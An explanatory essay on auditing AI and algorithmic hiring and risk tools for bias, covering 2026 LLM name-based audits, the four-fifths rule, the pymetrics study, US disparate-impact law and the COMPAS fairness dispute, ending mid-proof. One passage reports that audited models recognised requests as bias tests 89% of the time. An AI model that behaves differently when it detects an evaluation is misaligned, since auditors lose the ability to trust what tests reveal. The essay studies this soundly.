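Audits that use names have found little bias in the models of 2026. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 36 planned comparisons between groups, about two would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, and none remained significant after a correction for this. Ratings slightly favoured Black names, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale. In lending and triage, the test could have missed small penalties in how the models ranked people.

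Young and Matthews tested how 17 models would treat patients in pain. None of 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, whether the request stated the patient's group or only suggested it with a name. Pain ratings were equivalent across groups to within one point out of ten, but one of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models chose to prescribe strong opioids.

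Another study that stated each person's group outright did find differences. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 18 models to score applicants for a loan, a job interview and a flat. The prompts varied the description of the applicant, for example a young Black woman with a degree, and kept the finances or work record the same. On a 100-point scale, Black applicants scored 0.94 to 1.62 points higher than White ones, women 0.37 to 0.72 points higher than men, and people with degrees 1.22 to 2.13 points higher than people without.

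White men without degrees had the lowest average in all three settings. In hiring they scored 92.71, compared with 96.37 for Black women with degrees. Both scores are high enough that the gap would matter mainly when an employer ranked many strong candidates. A degree can be fair to consider, but these applicants already met every essential requirement and had eight years of relevant experience. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed this difference, which follows class more closely.

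The wording of a job advert also affects how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with differently worded adverts. Assertive, "agentic" language lowered the scores of female candidates, and coded language that hinted at exclusion lowered those of non-White candidates. A model could therefore pass an audit that used neutral adverts and still treat applicants unequally at a firm that words its adverts differently.

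The type of decision also matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Some of the gap came from descriptive words, such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's.

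To separate the two influences, the researchers combined each kind of name with each kind of wording on 300 résumés. In the recruiter role, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models, by $1,208 for DeepSeek. Yet a DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. The two studies may have used different versions, but a model that favours women at one stage of hiring may not favour them at the next.

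### Gaps that the test creates

Some audits show a model two applicants and make it choose one. Chen and Xiao found that this rule can by itself produce a gap in selection rates between groups. When they prohibited ties, the models appeared to select other candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. The models also tended to pick whichever résumé came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent gap disappeared.

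The forced choices measured how the models broke ties, but gave little information about how they rated the applicants. The result is still relevant to a firm that uses a model to choose between two equally good people for one place, because the firm needs to know how the model breaks ties. But it is a mistake to apply a result from one procedure to another.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that candidates at the top of a list of four gained 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest effect of race or ethnicity on the same rankings, though the data aren't enough to establish that the effect of order was larger. Auditors can cancel out this effect by putting each group in each position equally often, but employers seldom do this with a real list of applicants.

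Models may also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. The researchers then asked what the request was for, and the models described it as a test of bias 89% of the time. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the equal rankings don't show that they were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore relied on disguised tests, in which the applications varied in quality and each group appeared equally often at every level. The models volunteered that these were bias tests only 2% of the time.

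### A name is not a race

Every matched-pair audit needs a cue to group membership, and the choice of cue can determine the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues: a first name, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement of the user's race. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, one cue indicated an advantage for Black users and another indicated a disadvantage. An auditor using a single cue would have found a different direction for the racial gap than the majority of cues indicated 32.4% of the time.

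One reason is that the models often don't connect the cue with the group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer a user's race, it identified 99.3% of Black users from an explicit statement of their race, but between 8.6% and 35.6% from names, depending on the list used. If a model gives the same answers to Tyrone and Greg, it may be treating Black and White users equally, or it may not associate the names with race.

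Cues also carry other information. A name can suggest class, education or nationality, and dialect changes the wording of the request. One of the three models, OLMo-2, never identified anyone as Black from dialect, but it still answered differently when the request was in African American English. A model whose answers differ may therefore be responding to the class a name suggests or to the grammar of a dialect.

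It isn't clear what would stay the same "if only the person's group changed", because a person's race affects where they grow up, which schools they attend and how others treat them. An audit avoids this question by changing the name on a résumé and keeping the rest fixed. It measures the effect of signalling race at one moment, and leaves out any effect of earlier discrimination on the applicant's schooling or career.

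Names can signal class as well as race, which limits what an audit can prove, but the results are still useful. If an employer's software rejects Lakisha and accepts an otherwise identical Emily, Lakisha has lost an interview because of her name, which is unfair whether the name signalled race, class or both. To attribute the gap to race, an auditor needs several names from different social backgrounds and more than one kind of cue.

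An audit that finds no difference in treatment is harder to interpret. The firm that recommended everyone from the north of the city and nobody from the south would pass any matched-pair audit, whatever names the auditor tried, because its model uses only postcodes. It would still recommend 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

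## Equal results: selection rates in a hiring system built to be unbiased

The postcode model produces disparate impact without disparate treatment, whatever the firm intended. A matched-pair audit can't detect this, so an auditor has to compare how often the system selects each group. The usual measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the postcode model it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

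### The four-fifths rule

Federal guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, for deciding when a gap is large enough to investigate. Under this rule, a group suffers adverse impact (the guidelines' term for disparate impact) if its impact ratio is below 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, also considers whether the gap could be due to chance.

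Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, check for chance with a *two-proportion z-test*. If *s*_A and *s*_B are the two selection rates, *n*_A and *n*_B the numbers of applicants, and *p̂* the share selected from both groups together, then

*z* = (*s*_A − *s*_B) / √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B)]

If the system's true selection rate were the same for both groups, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

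Suppose a firm selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Overall the firm selected 90 of 200, so *p̂* = 0.45 and *z* = 0.3/√(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.02) = 4.3. The gap is both large and very unlikely to be chance. In the other two cases below, only one of the two conditions holds:

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | *z* | Adverse impact? |
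|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 | 4.3 | Yes |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 | No, could easily be chance |
| 2,500 of 5,000 | 2,250 of 5,000 | 0.90 | 5.0 | No, ratio above 0.8 |

The rule is lenient towards employers that select most applicants. If a screen passes 95% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the limit, but the screen rejects group B four times as often as group A.

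### Gaps that disappear in the total

The result also depends on which decisions the auditor counts together. Imagine that one vendor's software screens applicants for a finance job and a warehouse job:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 for group B |
| Warehouse job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 for group A |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

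Selection rates differ severely between the groups within each job, even though they are equal overall. Someone from group B who wants to work in finance gains nothing from group B's higher selection rate for warehouse jobs.

Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the software selects 20% of applicants from each group for the finance job and 60% for the warehouse job. If 80 people from group A apply to the warehouse and 20 to finance, and group B does the reverse, the software selects 52 people from A and 28 from B. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although the software selected both groups at the same rate for each job.

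### Four million applications to pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling data had concealed gaps in selection rates in hiring software whose makers had tried to remove bias. The assessment company pymetrics gave them its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under their agreement, the company could ask for confidential information to be removed but could not veto the findings.

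Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. Applicants don't submit a name or photograph to the model. It gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the software recommends those who score above 0.5. On average it recommends 58% of applicants, and employers typically reject the rest without looking at them.

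Pymetrics sought to debias every model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. When Harver (2022) bought pymetrics, it called the company "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments". Pymetrics researchers had also published their own analysis, which pooled all the applications and found no gap that would call for scrutiny under US law.

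Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position separately, as the guidelines intend, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
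| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% | 2.03% | 1.09% |

If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in each affected position, it would have recommended 11,513 more Black applications and 29,320 more Asian ones. At the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, the increase would have been 29 recommendations for every 100 Black applications.

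The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to allow for chance findings among so many tests. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) would show adverse impact against Black applicants. Comparing each group with whichever group did best also tends to exaggerate gaps. But the same procedure flagged only four positions for white applicants, so this exaggeration can't explain most of the 82.

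The affected positions received more than their share of applications, partly because the *z*-test detects a gap more easily when there are many applicants. About 17% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions. Only 17 positions had adverse impact against women, and one had adverse impact against men.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the contrast between the pooled and separate results with an example like the one above, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. But the pooled figure more likely averaged positions that had large gaps with many others that had small gaps or none. If large gaps had cancelled out, many positions would have had adverse impact against white applicants, and only four did.

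The same summary says that hiring tools "increase racial bias", but the study can't show this without knowing whom these employers would have chosen if they hadn't used the software. We also can't tell by comparing the 10.62% with the 7% of jobs at which employers discriminated against Black names in Kline and colleagues' experiment. The applicants in that experiment had equivalent qualifications, whereas the people who played the games may have differed in ways that matter for the job.

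### Why debiasing may have failed

The data don't show what caused the gaps. In an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, an economist on the research team, guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures players' tolerance for risk by having them pop balloons. Bana repeats a friend's remark that risk aversion looks very different in someone at the poverty line than in someone who has never missed a meal. If that is right, the game could disadvantage people by class as well as race, though the study has no data on class.

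The target may be another cause, because it records whom the firm employs, not who does the job well. If most of the staff come from one group, the model may learn habits that are common in that group but irrelevant to the work. Bana suspects that many of these workforces weren't very diverse, but the researchers had no data on them.

A model can also pass a test before release and fail in use. The company could check each model only on people whose results it already had, and the people who later applied for a particular job may have been different from them. This would be an ordinary statistical failure, and the remedy is to test the model again on the real applicants.

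As far as the press coverage shows, neither pymetrics nor its owner, Harver, has publicly responded to the findings. Harver did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026), and Marketplace could not reach pymetrics.

### How far the findings reach

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out many positions and affected people. They expect that this led them to undercount adverse impact, which is probably right for the totals. But the gap for a single position could be larger or smaller than it appears if applicants who state their race tend to get different scores from those who don't.

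Many of the positions may also have been outside the United States. Only 16% of applicants listed the US as their country, though more than half listed no country, and the most common city in the data was London. The study applies a US standard to every position, so adverse impact in a position does not necessarily mean the employer could face a claim under US law.

The data end in 2022 and cover one vendor, whose games differ from software that reads résumés. They don't include job performance. The researchers don't know how each employer used the recommendations, although they think applicants who weren't recommended had little chance.

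### Rejection by every employer

When many employers buy from one vendor, the same people may be rejected everywhere. Of those who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Only 522 people applied to ten, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received no recommendation.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these figures with what would happen if each position decided independently. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, then about 3% (0.418⁴) of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate instead, and found that more people were rejected everywhere than independence would predict, for every number of applications they examined.

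Part of the reason is that at least 42 models served more than one company, and a model gives an applicant the same score each time it evaluates the same games. Even when the models differ, pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so playing badly once may affect later applications throughout that period. Few people applied to two companies with the same model, so most of the excess must have another explanation.

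One possible explanation is that some applicants were weaker than others. Suppose four employers judge applicants separately, and each rejects 20% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones. With equal numbers of both, the average rejection rate is 40%, so if rejections were independent, all four employers would reject 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of applicants. In fact, all four would reject (0.2⁴ + 0.6⁴)/2 = 6.6%, even though they share no software.

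Bommasani and colleagues tried to rule this out with Kline and colleagues' data, in which rejections across employers did match what would be expected if employers decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had written their fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had little difference in quality to agree about, whereas real applicants do differ. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that lacking a measure of applicant quality affects their finding. Without that measure, the study can't show how much of the repeated rejection comes from employers sharing a vendor.

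They also asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its other models, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 models. But people seldom apply so widely. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed them, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

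Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that employers' use of the same algorithm does as much harm as it seems to. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A person who narrowly misses the first job may get the second, because the first employer has already taken the top candidate. On this view, passing more screens matters little unless it changes who gets hired.

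The arithmetic is correct about how many people go without work, but complaints of unfairness are usually about who those people are. When employers share a model, one mistake can lead all of them to reject the same person. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms together can hold more information about candidates than one does. They also observe that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when it comes from a single algorithm. The pymetrics study supports this, since the researchers could compare 156 employers only because one company held all the records.

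### Where US law stands

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court extended it to disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

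A low impact ratio has never been enough to win such a case. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes three steps:

1. The applicants show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical gap.
2. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

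The pymetrics findings apply only to the first step. Bommasani and colleagues say they can't tell whether the company could have built less discriminatory models that met the same business need.

The federal government now opposes the doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, is unconstitutional. The office reads Title VII as covering only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

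This opinion binds the EEOC but is not a court ruling, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out. Title VII has not changed, and applicants can still sue under it or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines from January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

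Evidence may also become harder to obtain. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end a 1966 rule that made companies report their workers' race and sex, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The agency used those reports to look for signs of discrimination, although they covered employees, not applicants, and so could not have revealed the pymetrics gaps directly.

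New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, regulates hiring software directly. Under this law, pymetrics has an independent auditor calculate its impact ratios every year, as Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment* explains to applicants. But the city's guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all of that data. The finance and warehouse software described earlier would get a perfect ratio of 1 in an audit done this way. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it applies to them.

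Another open question is how far a vendor is responsible for what its software does at other companies. HR Dive describes an ongoing lawsuit in which job applicants allege that hiring tools made by the software company Workday discriminate. Because they are suing the vendor, the case could matter to many employers.

### Whether unequal results are unfair

The main objection to judging a system by its results is that groups may differ in something the job requires. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A hold a nursing licence, compared with 30 of 100 in group B, and an employer selects everyone who has one. The impact ratio is 0.5. This rule is reasonable for a hospital hiring nurses, even if unequal access to training is an injustice that somebody else should correct, but in a warehouse it would disproportionately exclude group B for no good reason. The ratio is the same in both cases, so it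 can't be used on its own to judge whether the rule is justified.

The Office of Legal Counsel adds that liability for unequal results pushes employers to decide by race. For example, to raise its ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, the hospital would have to select 48 people from group B instead of 30, and the extra 18 would have no licence. If it waived the licence requirement only for group B, it would commit disparate treatment to avoid disparate impact. The Office therefore treats tests and other selection procedures as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.

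In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. She says the legal question about any screening device has always been "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The hospital can answer that easily, unlike the warehouse. On this account, a low ratio is a reason to ask for evidence of this, and an employer that has it need not change its selection rates.

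This reply is persuasive for software in particular, because a test of intent works poorly when nobody chose the rule that produced the gap. The firm with the postcode model never set out to exclude group B, and it could truthfully say that postcode improves its predictions. Presuming that such a model is job-related assumes what the firm ought to show.

The pymetrics figures don't prove that the software rejected better applicants in favour of worse ones, or show that people who play the games the way a firm's current staff do are better at the job. The employer is in the best position to find out, since a rejected applicant can't see how well the others do the job. Bana recommends regularly letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they perform. If the people the software would have rejected do the job just as well, the employer has no reason to keep the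 screen. If they do worse, the employer still has to check whether a given score predicts the same job performance for Black and white applicants.

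## Three definitions of a fair prediction and why they conflict

An employer tests for *calibration within groups* when it checks whether a given score predicts the same job performance for Black and white applicants. It tests for *demographic parity* when it compares the two groups' selection rates. A capable applicant whom the software rejected may instead care about *error-rate balance*, which means that the software rejects capable applicants at the same rate in each group.

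Researchers have proposed all three as definitions of a fair prediction. For arithmetic reasons, even an impartial system can't satisfy them all if its predictions are imperfect and the groups have different *base rates*, meaning that the predicted outcome occurs in a larger share of one group than of the other.

### What each definition compares

A yes-or-no prediction can turn out in four ways. For a court tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, they are:

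| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | True negative (TN) | False positive (FP) |
| Reoffended | False negative (FN) | True positive (TP) |

For yes-or-no predictions, each definition compares a share of these counts between groups. They differ in whom they count in the denominator.

Demographic parity requires the flagged share, (TP + FP)/everyone, to be the same in each group. It addresses the complaint that a system selects members of a group too rarely or, in court, too often. It does not depend on whether the predictions are right, so a tool could satisfy it by flagging the riskiest tenth of one group and a random tenth of the other.

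Error-rate balance, also called equalised odds, compares people who had the same outcome and requires two error rates to be equal across groups. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is FP/(FP + TN), the share of people who did not reoffend that the tool flagged. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is FN/(FN + TP), the share of reoffenders that the tool missed. Under this definition, a tool is unfair if it flags Black defendants who did not reoffend at a higher rate than other defendants who did not reoffend. In hiring, a flag marks a candidate as suitable, so the equivalent complaint is about false negatives, the capable people the software passes over.

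Calibration within groups compares people who got the same score. If *Y* is 1 for people who have the outcome and *S* is the score, it requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, group A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, group B) for every score *s*

Its yes-or-no form is *predictive parity*, which requires the *positive predictive value* (PPV) to be the same in each group. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, or TP/(TP + FP). Both versions address the complaint that one score means different things for different people. Women had grounds for that complaint about the COMPAS risk score, which overstated their risk. In Broward County, Florida, 47.5% of the women it rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

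Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once someone sets a threshold. If everyone above the threshold scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, 90% of positive predictions are correct in the first group and 60% in the second, even though the scores are calibrated in both.

The names of these definitions vary. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls demographic parity "statistical parity". The denominators are also easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides false positives by the number of people flagged and calls the result the false positive rate. That share is 1 − PPV, and equalising it gives predictive parity, the rival criterion.

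Which definition seems natural depends partly on a person's role. A judge can see that a defendant has been flagged but not what the defendant will do, and so wants to know how reliable the flag is. Defendants know how they intend to behave, and want to know how the tool treats people who behave that way. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) similarly suggests that predictive parity matters more to decision-makers and error-rate balance more to applicants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, both sides can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike, because people can be alike in their scores or in what they go on to do.

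### The dispute over COMPAS

The two sides argued publicly in 2016. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, had used a public-records request to get the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the pretrial scores and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the software labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated scores of 5 or higher as flags and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

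| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS did not use race as an input. But among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated white defendants as lower risk far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

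Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, analysed the same data. Its statement, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company defended COMPAS on the grounds of predictive parity, meaning that a flag was about as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones.

The gap between 63% and 59% is right at the limit of what auditors would attribute to chance (*z* = 1.96 on the *z*-test they use for selection rates). If it is real, it runs in the opposite direction from ProPublica's complaint, since flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely to reoffend than flagged white defendants. Unflagged Black defendants also reoffended more often than unflagged white defendants (35% versus 29%). The same eight counts therefore suggest that COMPAS was too harsh on Black defendants when we compare error rates, but if anything too lenient when we compare reoffending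 rates among people given the same prediction.

Raising the threshold, which critics also said ProPublica had set too low, does not remove the racial disparity in false flags. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as flags, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Chouldechova found that the score was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at thresholds of 4 and above, but that the error rates were unequal across the range. Criminal records do not explain all of the difference. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

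The exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that it had matched 3.75% to the wrong records. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also reports an important error in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. But the two standards would still conflict if the numbers changed somewhat, because the conflict follows from how the quantities are defined.

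### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed this with one equation, which takes three steps to derive. Consider a group of *n* people with base rate *p*.

1. In this group, *np* people reoffend. The tool flags all of them except the share it misses, so TP = *np*(1 − FNR).
2. Among flagged people, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
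3. The other *n*(1 − *p*) people do not reoffend, so FPR = FP/[*n*(1 − *p*)].

Putting the first two results into the third, *n* cancels and leaves

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have the same PPV, as predictive parity requires, and the same FNR. The last two factors are then the same for both groups, so their false positive rates are proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of the outcome. If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless one of the other factors is zero.

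Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group, base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
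| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The equation gives the same false positive rates: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. In both groups the tool makes one false positive for every four true positives. Group A has more reoffenders, so it has more true positives and therefore more false positives, which fall on fewer people who do not reoffend. A person in group A who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

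We can also use the equation to see how much of the COMPAS gap comes from the base rates:

| | *p*/(1 − *p*) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Ratio | 1.63 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.91 |

If the positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Its flags were also slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which lowered the ratio, but not by enough to offset this.

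ProPublica's follow-up article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, reported that the disparity "arises inevitably from the test's design". Some imbalance is inevitable, but this particular one is not, because a designer has some choice about which error rate differs and by how much. The alternatives can be unattractive, though. Chouldechova estimates that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate and the same PPV (59%) as white defendants would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

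How much the imbalance harms people depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which flagged defendants get the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the shortest. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white people is the gap between the longest and shortest sentence, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months, then based on the COMPAS figures, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve an average of about 2.6 months more than comparable white defendants. Black reoffenders would serve about 2.4 months more than white reoffenders, because the tool misses a smaller share of them. If a flag instead brings help with housing or drug treatment, the white reoffenders whom the tool misses have the most reason to complain.

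### Four tools for the same two groups

A designer who dislikes the false positive rates of 20% and 5% can aim for something else. The table below compares the tool from the example with three others for the same two groups. Each cell gives group A's figure, then group B's.

| Tool | Number flagged | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPV and FNR | 500, 200 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% |
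| Equal error rates | 500, 320 | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Equal PPV and flag rates | 200, 200 | 80%, 80% | 68%, 20% | 8%, 5% |
| No false positives | 100, 40 | 100%, 100% | 80%, 80% | 0%, 0% |

With equal error rates, the tool wrongly flags law-abiding people at the same rate in both groups. But a flagged person now has an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B. A judge who detains everyone with a flag would detain people from group B on weaker evidence, and a judge who noticed this would have a reason to treat the two groups differently.

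The tool with equal error rates also flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so it fails demographic parity. This happens whenever base rates differ and such a tool predicts better than chance. A group's flag rate is *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR, where *p* is its base rate. With the same error rates in both groups, the flag rate depends on *p* unless 1 − FNR equals FPR, in which case the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often and is no better than random selection.

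A tool can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, as the one with equal PPV and flag rates shows, but that tool misses 68% of the reoffenders in group A and 20% of those in group B. Chouldechova does not apply demographic parity to courts, because it is hard to see why a risk tool should flag groups at equal rates when they reoffend at different rates. The case for demographic parity is stronger in employment or university admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions.

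The tool without false positives can satisfy predictive parity and error-rate balance together. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* lists this as an exception to Chouldechova's result. If every flag is correct, (1 − PPV)/PPV is zero, and so is the false positive rate in each group, whatever the base rates. But among the people the tool doesn't flag, 400 of the 900 in group A go on to reoffend (44%), compared with 160 of the 960 in group B (17%). The tool therefore fails calibration, which applies to every score, including low ones, whereas predictive parity concerns only flagged people.

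### The theorem for scores

Once we require calibration at every score, the exception for tools without false positives closes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this independently of Chouldechova. They consider scores between 0 and 1 that a court or company treats as probabilities, and they set three conditions:

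- *Calibration within groups.* In each group, a share *v* of the people with score *v* have the outcome. (This is slightly stricter than the definition above, because the score must also be the correct probability.)
- *Balance for the positive class.* People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class.* People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

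The balance conditions extend error-rate balance from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. A share 1 − *p* of the group has average *x* and a share *p* has average *y*, so

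(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which gives *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

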